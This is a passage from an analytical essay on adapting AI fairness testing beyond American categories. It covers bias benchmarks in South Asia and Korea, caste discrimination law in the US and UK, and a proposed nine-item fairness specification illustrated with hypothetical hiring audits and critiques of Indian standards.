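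Like the Korean team, both groups added questions about region. The Bangladesh questions cover people from particular districts as well as Adivasis, tea-garden workers and Rohingya refugees. Gomes and colleagues also wrote questions about marital status, education, mental health, and age and politics. They kept a question if at least two of a panel of three university students recognised the intended group and the panel rated the attitude as common enough. This is a much weaker check than Korea's survey, because the students were mostly in their early twenties and may not know what older or rural people think.

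All four models that Gomes and colleagues tested favoured stereotyped answers in both languages, but English scores did not predict Bangla ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was more biased in Bangla (0.22) than in English (0.15), while the other three were less biased in Bangla. The small open-weight model Qwen3-4B had a regional bias score of 0.20 in English and 0.00 in Bangla. That zero is not a reason to trust the model, because it gave the correct answer, "not enough information", to only 7% of all the ambiguous Bangla questions. On the regional questions, it was probably still picking people, but without consistently favouring the stereotype or its opposite.

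Changing the instructions also mattered. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored anywhere from 0.26 to 0.48 in English depending on their wording.

For Pakistan, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the questions translated from English correctly, but only 49% of the new ones. Hashmat and colleagues attribute such drops to models' poor grasp of Pakistani society. But low accuracy need not mean prejudice, since some of the new questions concern levels of politeness in Urdu, which the models often misunderstood even when the context was clear.

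### Ethnicity and colonial history in African health care

Changing the groups in a test may not be enough if a system works badly for a whole country. In *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning*, Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2023) list characteristics that could matter for medical AI in Africa. They argue that American racial categories do not carry over directly, because most Africans identify by nationality or ethnic group and health surveys there do not usually record race. Africa has more than 3,000 ethnic groups and 2,000 languages. Race does matter in some places, such as South Africa.

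Their list also includes colonial history and national income, which are attributes of countries, not individuals. Suppose a model detects 90% of skin-disease cases in the United States but only 70% in Ghana, with the same rate for every Ghanaian ethnic group. A test comparing ethnic groups within Ghana would find equal true-positive rates. Only a comparison between countries would show the failure, which may have occurred because the developers had few images of dark skin.

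Colonial rule can also create gaps within a country. One expert told the researchers that the colonial powers had favoured five or six of Zambia's 72 tribes, and that the west of the country was still better educated as a result. A tester in Zambia would record ethnicity or region, but would need to know this history to understand the gap in education.

The team's later study, *The Case for Globalizing Fairness*, combined a literature review with surveys and interviews. Of the 57 experts who completed a survey, between 52% and 90% thought each characteristic on the list was likely to affect how well AI worked for Africans. The researchers also surveyed 672 members of the public in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda. Only 18% to 36% expected any given characteristic to make AI work better or worse for them personally. The two groups may disagree less than these figures suggest,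 because the experts were judging the effect on Africans in general.

Of 28 experts asked about colonialism, 16 thought its history affected the use of AI in former colonies. Among the public, 9% saw a definite link between colonialism and AI, 36% saw a possible link and 55% saw none. South Africans were the most likely to see at least a possible link.

The survey of the public was in English and required a high-school education and some familiarity with AI, so it left out many of the people who might fare worst. Both surveys measured opinions, not the performance of any medical system, so they can suggest what to test but cannot show which gaps exist.

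### Caste in American law

American federal employment law bans discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but does not mention caste. The best-known attempt to apply existing law to caste began in 2020, when California's civil rights agency sued the technology company Cisco and two of its managers over the treatment of a Dalit engineer. The agency sued on grounds including religion and ancestry (California Civil Rights Department, 2022). Cisco denied discrimination.

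In 2022, a state appeal court held that the engineer's private arbitration agreement with Cisco could not stop the agency from suing. It also held that the trial court should have considered his fears for his family's safety in India before refusing to let him remain anonymous. People who fear being identified as Dalit may also hesitate to tell an employer their caste for a fairness test.

The agency dropped its case against the two managers in April 2023 but continued to sue Cisco (Bharath, 2023, *Caste discrimination case against two Cisco engineers is dismissed*). In June 2024, LatestLaws' *U.S. Court penalises California State department in Caste Discrimination Lawsuit* (2024) reported a $2,000 sanction against the agency. The sanction was not a ruling on whether Cisco had discriminated.

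In February 2023, Seattle became the first American city to ban caste discrimination by name, in areas including employment and housing. The ordinance, which remains in force, defines caste by inherited status, marriage within the group and social barriers, without mentioning a particular religion or country.

Later that year, California's legislature passed a bill that would have listed caste as part of ancestry. An earlier version had made it a separate protected attribute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2023, saying that state law already prohibited caste discrimination. California's statute therefore does not name caste, and claimants have to rely on categories such as ancestry.

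### Caste in British law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines race to include colour, nationality and "ethnic or national origins". It also allowed ministers to add caste to that definition, and in 2013 Parliament required them to do so.

Before any minister had acted, a domestic worker named Tirkey sued the couple who had brought her from India to Britain. She said they had treated her as a low-status servant, partly because of her caste. The couple argued that the law could not already cover caste, because Parliament had made special provision for adding it. In *Chandhok & Anor v Tirkey* (2014), the Employment Appeal Tribunal let the claim go ahead. It held that caste was not a protected attribute in its own right, but that "ethnic origins" could include descent and so could cover many of the facts that make up a person's caste.

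An employment tribunal ruled in Tirkey's favour in September 2015. It found racial harassment and indirect religious discrimination, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Tirkey v Chandok and another* (2015). Tirkey argued that she was Adivasi. Indian law classes most Adivasis as Scheduled Tribes rather than Scheduled Castes, but her lawyers could rely on her descent without choosing between caste and tribe.

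The government then asked the public whether to name caste in the Act. Of the 16,138 people and organisations that replied, 53% preferred to rely on court decisions, 18% wanted legislation and 22% rejected both. These figures are a poor guide to public opinion because more than 60% of the replies came from organised campaigns. In *Caste in Great Britain and equality law* (2018), the UK Government chose to rely on the Tirkey ruling and promised to repeal the duty.

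The duty is still in the Act, but no government has carried it out. In March 2025 a minister said there were no plans to change the Act (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025). But on 22 December another minister said the government was considering whether the existing remedies were adequate (Parallel Parliament, *Castes*, 2025).

### Whether to name caste

Supporters of naming caste in the law want victims and employers to be certain of their legal position. The Tirkey ruling came from a fairly junior appeal court, so a higher court could overturn it. The ruling may also fail to cover some cases. In a 2011 British case, a tribunal ruled out a man's ethnic origin as an explanation for his mistreatment because he and the people he accused came from the same caste. The government replied that the mistreatment was about class, and that it did not want to extend the law to social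 status.

Ministers also argued that only three cases involving caste had reached the British courts. This is weak evidence that discrimination is rare, because people may not sue when the law is unclear. Humanists UK's *Caste discrimination* cites estimates that it could affect 50,000 to 200,000 people in Britain. The same page quotes the equality regulator's complaint that the 2018 decision left victims with limited protection.

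Some opponents fear that naming caste would cast suspicion on South Asians. The Hindu American Foundation, an advocacy group, has sued California's agency, accusing it of linking caste to Hinduism and to people of Indian descent. The foundation lost in August 2023 and amended its complaint twice, according to The Wire. It has since taken the case to a federal appeals court (Hindu American Foundation's *HAF Asks Ninth Circuit*). A definition like Seattle's would partly address this objection because it could apply to any religion, but South Asians would probably still face most of the questions about caste.

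The British government's other main objection was that nobody had agreed on a definition of caste. A court can decide a case without one by looking at the facts, as it did for Tirkey, but a fairness test needs a definition because the tester has to put every applicant in a group.

Suppose an American company hires 35% of its white applicants, 40 of 100 upper-caste Indian applicants, and 10 of 50 Dalit applicants from India. If it records everyone of Indian descent as one group, that group's hiring rate is 50 out of 150, or 33%, and its impact ratio relative to white applicants is 0.95. The ratio between Dalit and upper-caste applicants is 0.50. A Dalit applicant might be able to sue under ancestry law, but the company's own figures would not show the caste disparity.

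A statute that names caste would not by itself produce the missing figures on caste. Seattle bans caste discrimination but does not make employers record anyone's caste. Northern Ireland has figures on employees' religion because the law separately requires employers to collect them.

### Where the evidence is thin

Researchers in India found that tests built for American groups could miss local prejudice, and results from Korea, Bangladesh and Pakistan fit that pattern. The teams in all three countries had to add questions about region, and the American questions about religion carried over badly, though most of those about disability needed little change.

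Three countries are a small sample, and the teams in Bangladesh and Pakistan borrowed their method from Korea. The evidence on mandatory records comes from one small territory with two main communities, and it concerns employers' workforces, not algorithms. The evidence on caste abroad comes from two countries and a handful of disputes. None of these studies covers Latin America, or groups such as Japan's Burakumin and Nigeria's Osu, who also face discrimination because of their descent.

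## What a context-sensitive fairness specification must state

A fairness specification is a written statement of what counts as fair treatment for one system in one place. Many of the failures in the earlier sections began with a choice that nobody had written down, such as which population a toolkit used for comparison or why Delhi Police treated a score of 80% as a match. Writing these choices down lets other people see and dispute them, though developers can still choose badly.

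### The nine items

1. The decision and its legal setting. A model that selects Dalits at half the rate of other applicants may be unlawful in an Indian public office and lawful in a private firm next door.
2. The groups and their level of detail. A passing ratio for the Scheduled Castes as a whole can conceal a failing one for a single community.
3. The comparison population. Hazelwood, the dispute over Black teachers near St. Louis, could turn on whether the comparison included the city.
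4. The source of group data and its safeguards. Software that guesses caste from names can hide a serious gap, and a leaked list can help people find someone to attack.
5. The measure and its threshold. Nobody derived 0.8 from evidence about caste, and an authority that follows India's reservation rules exactly can fall below it.
6. The permitted remedy. New Haven broke the law when it discarded an exam because of a racial gap, whereas an Indian state may have to reserve posts by caste.
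7. The route of appeal. Bismillah Bee found the real owner of the car that software had linked to her husband, and officials still refused her a food card.
8. Who answers for failure. Telangana would not release its source code because the supplier had rights over it, so outsiders could not check the work of either.
9. When to revise the document. Telangana divided its Scheduled Castes into three groups in 2025, and a test written a year earlier would not match the new quotas.

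### One model and three employers

Suppose a company sells a program that scores résumés from 0 to 100. Three employers use it to decide whom to interview: a private company in New York City, an Indian state hiring engineers for public posts, and a private software firm in Bengaluru. They all use the same program, but their fairness specifications differ on almost every item.

| Item | American private employer | Indian state | Indian private firm |
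|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and law | Interviews; Title VII, state and city law | Interviews for public posts; the constitution and reservation rules | Interviews; statutes on sex, disability and transgender people |
| Groups | Race, sex and the two combined; caste if many applicants are South Asian | Reservation categories and official subgroups; Dalits of every religion | Sex and disability by law; caste and religion by choice |
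| Comparison population | Applicants, and qualified workers nearby | Everyone eligible who applied | Applicants, and graduates of colleges in the region |
| Group data | Voluntary form, kept away from recruiters | Caste certificates, plus a voluntary survey | Voluntary survey held by an outside tester |
| Measure and threshold | Ratio to the highest group's rate; investigate below 0.8 or if the gap is significant | Correct use of reservations; equal scoring errors | Ratio to the highest group's rate, with a trigger chosen in advance |
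| Remedy | Change the model for everyone | Correct the scores, then apply reservations | Change the model for everyone; recruit more widely |
| Appeal | Company review, then agency and court | Review before the final list, then the high court | Company panel with an outside member |
| Who answers | The employer, and possibly the supplier | The recruiting authority | A named director, and the supplier by contract |
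| Revision | Yearly, and when the law changes | Before each recruitment | Yearly, and after each new version of the model |

New York City's audit rules determine much of the American company's list of groups, because they require impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rules do not cover caste, so a company with many applicants of Indian descent would have to add it. The Indian state needs a list of the legal categories for its reservation check and a wider list that includes Dalit Christians for its discrimination check. The Bengaluru firm has no quotas to fill, so it can accept how people describe themselves.

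All three employers can start with their applicants as the comparison population. But if the Bengaluru firm finds most of its candidates through staff referrals, few Dalits may hear about the jobs, and a test on applicants will not reveal this. A second comparison, with local engineering graduates, might reveal it.

The firm also has to ask for data that the state already holds. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the firm interviews 200, and an outside tester surveys all the applicants about caste.

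| Answer | Applicants | Interviewed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Category | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Other Backward Classes | 280 | 56 | 20% |
| Dalit | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| Adivasi | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| No answer | 300 | 38 | 13% |

The impact ratio for Dalits is 0.14 / 0.30 = 0.47, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in 500. The Adivasi figure is much weaker evidence, because one more interview would raise the rate from 10% to 15%.

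The 300 people who did not answer could also change the result. If 100 of them are Dalits, and those 100 include all 38 nonrespondents who got interviews, the true interview rate for Dalits is 52 out of 200, or 26%. That is an extreme case, but the specification should state how many people must answer before the firm relies on the survey.

The tester could avoid the survey by submitting the same résumés twice with different surnames. If the scores hardly change, the surname is not causing the gap, but the model may still be giving lower scores to résumés that list colleges where many Dalits study. Because the name test checks for only one cause, the survey is better for finding the gap itself.

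Suppose the model selects 25% of white applicants in New York, the highest rate of any group, and 18% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.72, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so the company should check whether the scores predict good work. But the specification cannot treat that rule as permanent while the EEOC is withdrawing its guidelines.

The state needs a different measure because filling a quota can hide a scoring error. Suppose it has 100 interview places, 15 of them reserved for Scheduled Castes. With accurate scores, 12 Scheduled Caste applicants would win open places and another 15 would take the reserved ones, for a total of 27. If the model scores their résumés too low, only four might win open places. The reserved places would still fill, but the total would fall to 19. An official who checked only the quota would find nothing wrong, although eight Scheduled Caste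 applicants would have lost an interview.

To find this error, the state could ask experienced engineers to mark a random sample of résumés without seeing the applicants' names or the model's scores. If the model scores General Category applicants one point below the engineers' marks on average, and Scheduled Caste applicants six points below, the scores do not mean the same thing for both groups. The state should correct the model before applying the reservations.

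The remedies differ more sharply than the measures. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores or set different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex, and this ban probably covers this model. The New York company can drop an irrelevant feature or replace the program, as long as it does so for everyone. The Indian state must keep caste out of the score and then use caste to allocate places. The Bengaluru firm may choose to set a quota, but it should not use answers that people gave only for a test. It would have to ask them again for the new purpose.

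Each employer should tell rejected applicants that a program scored them and let a person with authority correct the result. The state has to do this before the list is final, because restoring one applicant later may displace another. Applicants for the state jobs can also go to a high court, and those in New York can complain to the EEOC and then sue. A Dalit applicant to the Bengaluru firm probably has no legal claim if a neutral program caused the gap, so the company's own panel may be the only appeal.

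An employer may try to blame the supplier of its screening software. In Mobley v. Workday, a US federal judge ruled in 2024 that applicants could pursue claims against such a supplier as the employers' agent. The Indian state cannot transfer its constitutional duties by buying a program, and it should refuse any contract that prevents an independent audit. The Bengaluru firm can write the right to an independent audit into its contract and name a director who must act on the results.

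### Standards and methods that supply a measure

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a standards body in India's Department of Telecommunications, issued a voluntary standard in 2023 for rating the fairness of AI systems. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) describes open-source software that carries out the standard's three steps. The tester first answers a questionnaire that rates the risk of bias from 1 to 5 in seven areas, including the data, the model and human oversight. The tester then chooses measures and thresholds to suit the sector, and finally runs the tests.

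The software combines the results into a Bias Index for each protected attribute. If Mⱼ is the model's value on measure j, Bⱼ is the value for a baseline model regarded as fair, and n is the number of measures, then

Bias Index = √[(1/n) × sum over measures j of (Mⱼ − Bⱼ)²]

The Fairness Score is 1 minus the root mean square of the Bias Indexes, so the score depends on the baseline. If the baseline scores Dalits too low, an exact copy of that baseline still has a Bias Index of zero and a perfect Fairness Score of 1.

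This danger arose in the tool's only published trial. Prakash and colleagues say that India needs tests for caste and region, but they used the American COMPAS data and reduced race to Caucasian and non-Caucasian. The baseline they call fair had a selection-rate gap of 0.187, while the model they call racially biased had a gap of 0.106. The baseline was also further from equality on the other four measures.

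Their figures give the racially biased model a Bias Index of about 0.20. If the formula measured distance from equality instead, that model would score 0.18 and the baseline 0.38. They do not state which attribute the baseline's figures refer to, so the columns may not be comparable. They also code reoffending as 1, although their formulas treat 1 as the favourable outcome. A specification that named the groups and the favourable outcome would have prevented both problems.

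The standard also suits the résumé example poorly. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) reports that it mainly covers data in tables and models trained on labelled examples, and proposes extending it to unstructured text, which most résumés contain.

Another Indian standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' draft *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025), is identical to a 2021 international technical report. A shared text makes it easier for Indian firms to work with foreign customers, but the Bengaluru firm would need a separate document to specify its own groups and remedies.

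Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-level Bias Elimination through a Decoding Approach with Knowledge Augmentation*, try to build Indian constitutional values into the way a language model writes. Their method, AMBEDKAR, takes its name from B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader who chaired the constitution's drafting committee. It works in three steps:

1. A small model proposes several likely next words.
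2. A second model, trained on 10,000 questions and answers about Articles 14 to 17, estimates how likely each word is after the original prompt and after an altered one, in which "violent" might become "peaceful".
3. The system picks the word whose probability changes least.

The researchers measured bias by hiding caste and religion words in news passages and asking models to restore them. The bias score is the percentage restored correctly. With GPT-2 Large as the small model and Llama 3.2 as the checker, they report an average fall of 26.4 points for religion, although their figures for the six religions average about 24. The caste score fell by 15 points with this pair and by 23 with two sizes of GPT-2. With OpenHathi, a model built for Hindi, the religion score fell by only about 13 points, and more than half of that improvement concerned Hindus.

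These are real changes in the models' output, but the score is a doubtful measure of prejudice. A model that restores "Dalit" in a report about job quotas may be reproducing a fact about who was protesting. It would score 100 for that answer and 0 if it wrongly wrote "Muslim".

The constitutional training's lessons about equality accounted for less than half of the improvement. In a test of the method's components, the average caste score fell from 54 to 31 without that training and to 15 with it.

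In one example, the ordinary model was given a prompt about an election candidate who felt discriminated against, and it wrote about a Dalit candidate. Given the same prompt, the steered system wrote about a teacher who recognises that "personal identity can influence" public engagement. The steered system avoided a stereotype by deleting both the Dalit candidate and the complaint. If an employer used such a system to summarise résumés, the summaries might also omit an applicant's leadership of a Dalit students' association.

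Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cover 136 castes across five religions but leave out castes among Christians because they say caste divisions are limited in that group. However, many Indian Christians identify as Scheduled Caste.

### Proposals about groups and values

Sambasivan and colleagues call their agenda "recontextualise, empower, enable". Recontextualising means questioning Indian data and categories before building on them. Empowering means that developers let communities help identify problems, set expectations of fairness and design the system. Enabling means making it possible for journalists, courts, campaigners and officials to hold developers to account.

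The agenda is most useful on group data. It suggests collective consent, in which a community decides together how others may use its data, and data trusts, which hold data on people's behalf. The Bengaluru firm could ask a trust to hold the responses to its caste survey and release only totals. Applicants might then answer more willingly, because recruiters would never see their names beside their castes.

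Sambasivan and colleagues also call for interfaces that work without text, on cheap phones and through local intermediaries. An English appeal form on a website would not meet that standard. But they offer a research programme and leave employers to choose the threshold, the remedy and the person responsible.

In *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India*, Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022) adapt that agenda to language technology. They warn that developers who filter out "low-quality" text may remove the dialects of marginalised communities, and that reducing bias in one language could make it worse in another. If the Indian state accepts résumés in Hindi, Kannada and English, it should therefore test for bias in each language separately after every correction.

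In the roadmap, Bhatt and colleagues also ask "how fair is fair enough?" They argue that researchers usually don't state their answer and so risk imposing Western values on other people. They do not propose a number.

*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a legal proposal that goes further towards choosing a measure. It starts from the levels of justification that American courts demand when a government treats people differently. Courts apply the strictest level to race, an intermediate one to sex and the lightest to age. The framework then covers whether a model should exclude each attribute from its inputs, whether groups should get equal results, and whether a tester should ignore the attribute when deciding if two people are alike.

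In their section on India, Nguyen and colleagues add caste and suggest that caste and sex call for equal group results because India has reservations. This is a reasonable first guess, but reservations do not require equal selection rates. The framework's tentative ordering also implies that an attribute serious enough to require equal results should stay out of the model's inputs. But the Indian state has to keep caste out of scoring and use it in allocation, so its specification must treat the two stages separately.

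The framework covers only one of the three employers. Most hiring is private, but Nguyen and colleagues built the framework for tools that predict reoffending, because courts have detailed standards for judging governments.

### Guidelines on complaints and responsibility

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a government committee, address the items that technical proposals tend to neglect. The committee wants organisations to offer complaint channels in several languages, answer within a reasonable time and protect people from retaliation. Liability would depend on what each company did, how much risk it could foresee and how careful it was. The committee also recommends standard Indian data sets for testing fairness.

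These recommendations rest on the principle that AI should not discriminate against anyone, including people from marginalised communities. A February 2026 summary from the government's press office, PIB, shifts the emphasis to discrimination "particularly against marginalised communities". The difference resembles the dispute over the 2026 university rules, so a specification should state which version it follows.

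The glossary in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of some people or groups compared with others. A state that applied this definition literally would have to report its reservations as bias, although India's constitution allows these quotas.

The committee says regulators may later make some of its voluntary measures compulsory. Until then, the Bengaluru firm could publish a report, open a complaints desk and comply with the statutes without comparing castes.

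The table compares the proposals by item. None of them fixes a comparison population or a date for revising an employer's test.

| Proposal | Items it helps to fill | Items it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications standard, as Prakash and colleagues apply it | Decision, measure, a process for choosing thresholds | Lawful groups, comparison population, source of group data, remedy, appeal, who answers, revision |
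| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Groups, measure, a technical remedy | Decision, comparison population, threshold, appeal, who answers, revision |
| Sambasivan and colleagues | Groups, safeguards for data, access to redress | Comparison population, threshold, remedy, who answers, revision |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Groups, languages, missing data | Comparison population, threshold, remedy, appeal, who answers, revision |
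| Nguyen and colleagues | Legal setting, groups, kind of measure | Level of detail, comparison population, source of group data, threshold, remedy, revision |
| *India AI Governance Guidelines* | Appeal, who answers | Groups, comparison population, source of group data, measure, threshold, remedy, revision |

### Keeping the measures and changing the groups

People who agree that American tests transfer badly still disagree about what should replace them. The easiest option is to keep the formulas and replace race with caste, religion or region. Selection rates and error rates can be calculated for any group, and the software already exists, so an employer could start immediately. In West Bengal, a simple comparison of flagged voters by religion revealed an enormous gap without any new theory of fairness.

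This works well for the Bengaluru firm, where dividing one interview rate by the other was enough to show that Dalits got interviews at less than half the General Category rate. It also lets a company compare its offices in different countries.

Changing the list of groups fails for the Indian state. The reserved places were full whether 27 or 19 Scheduled Caste applicants got interviews, and an impact ratio does not show which total is correct. Changing the list also leaves every employer without a remedy or an appeal. It is therefore a good first step for a private firm that has no test, but a poor substitute for the other eight items.

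### Rebuilding with the communities affected

Advocates of rebuilding want the affected communities to help decide what the test is for. Dalit engineers may know that recruiters look down on certain colleges, or that an employment gap often means the applicant was caring for a relative. A developer might never think to test for either. Communities can also object to the system itself, as the sanitation workers did when cities made them wear cameras.

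The Bengaluru firm could pay a group of Dalit and Adivasi engineers to review the model's inputs before it buys the program. In practice, it is hard to choose who speaks for whom, because communities within the Scheduled Castes disagree about issues such as how to divide the quotas. Consultation also takes time, and a firm can ignore what it hears.

Appeals to "local values" can also protect a local hierarchy. Suppose the firm's managers say that clients prefer engineers from "good families", and that an American idea of equality should not override Indian custom. In many places that preference would favour upper castes. Sambasivan and colleagues list purity among the moral ideas that Western researchers may overlook, and people have long used ideas of purity to justify untouchability. They clearly do not intend that use, since they take their approach from anti-caste thought, but a manager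 could use their argument without sharing their opposition to caste.

Evidence that cultures differ does not justify the manager's position. Sambasivan and colleagues cite an experiment with children in seven societies, including India. Children in all seven came to dislike getting less than another child, but Western children were more likely to also dislike getting more. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone shares one sense of fairness, but not a reason to accept the preferences of whoever has more.

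Bhatt and colleagues claim that Indian ideas of fairness rest on restorative social justice. This describes Ambedkar's tradition and the case for reservations well, but not the Indian prison manuals that gave cleaning work to particular castes. A specification that appeals to local values should therefore state whose values it means, and the people at the bottom of the hierarchy should be able to reject the specification.

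### Starting from human rights

*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran et al., 2022) offers a way to set such a minimum. It argues that developers should start from the rights people already have under international agreements, then ask whom a system harms and how to repair the harm. This keeps each company from inventing its own ethics and gives people a claim against a local majority that is content with the existing order.

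The Universal Declaration of Human Rights bars distinctions based on language, religion, social origin and birth, which suit India better than American racial categories. Non-Western delegates also helped write it. Historians credit Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, with changing "all men" to "all human beings" in its first article.

This approach gives the Bengaluru firm a reason to protect Dalits and Muslims where statutes provide little guidance. India has also ratified the International Labour Organization's convention on discrimination at work, which covers social origin and practices that have the effect of impairing equal opportunity. The convention allows the Indian state to take special measures such as reservations. The manager's preference for "good families" would be ruled out immediately.

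But human rights agreements are more useful for ruling out bad specifications than for filling in the details of good ones. An employer cannot work out from a right to equal treatment whether to investigate a ratio of 0.8 or 0.9, or whether to count everyone who applied or everyone who could have. The agreements are also hard to enforce. The Dalit applicant in Bengaluru could not normally sue a private firm under either document, and the United States has not ratified the convention. Governments also dispute what the agreements cover. The United Nations committee on racial discrimination treats caste as a form of descent, which its treaty protects, but India rejects that reading.

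### Refusing to classify people by caste

Some people would rather not record caste at all. Asking for it on a job form signals to applicants that caste still matters, and a leak could expose them to abuse. The historian Nicholas Dirks argued in *Castes of Mind* (2001) that British rule, with its surveys and censuses, turned caste into a more uniform and central identity than it had been. Software that guesses caste would also undo the choice of Tamils who gave up their caste surnames. Sambasivan and colleagues ask what risks come with identifying caste in models, but do not answer the question.

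The Indian state cannot follow this advice while it has reservations to fill, though it can hide the categories from the people and software that score résumés. The New York company could leave out caste, but its figures for Asians would then not show any gap between Dalit and upper-caste applicants.

The Bengaluru firm could test the program with invented résumés instead of asking real people their caste. This test would catch a model that reacts to surnames but miss one that reacts to colleges, so the gap between the 14% and 30% interview rates would persist undetected.

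Northern Ireland's experience suggests that monitoring does not have to deepen a division, because enquiries about religious discrimination fell while employers kept their records. But a society with two main communities is a weak guide to India's many castes. The Bengaluru firm could limit that risk by running its survey once a year, having the outside tester delete individual answers after the calculation, and publishing results only for groups large enough that nobody can identify a person in them.
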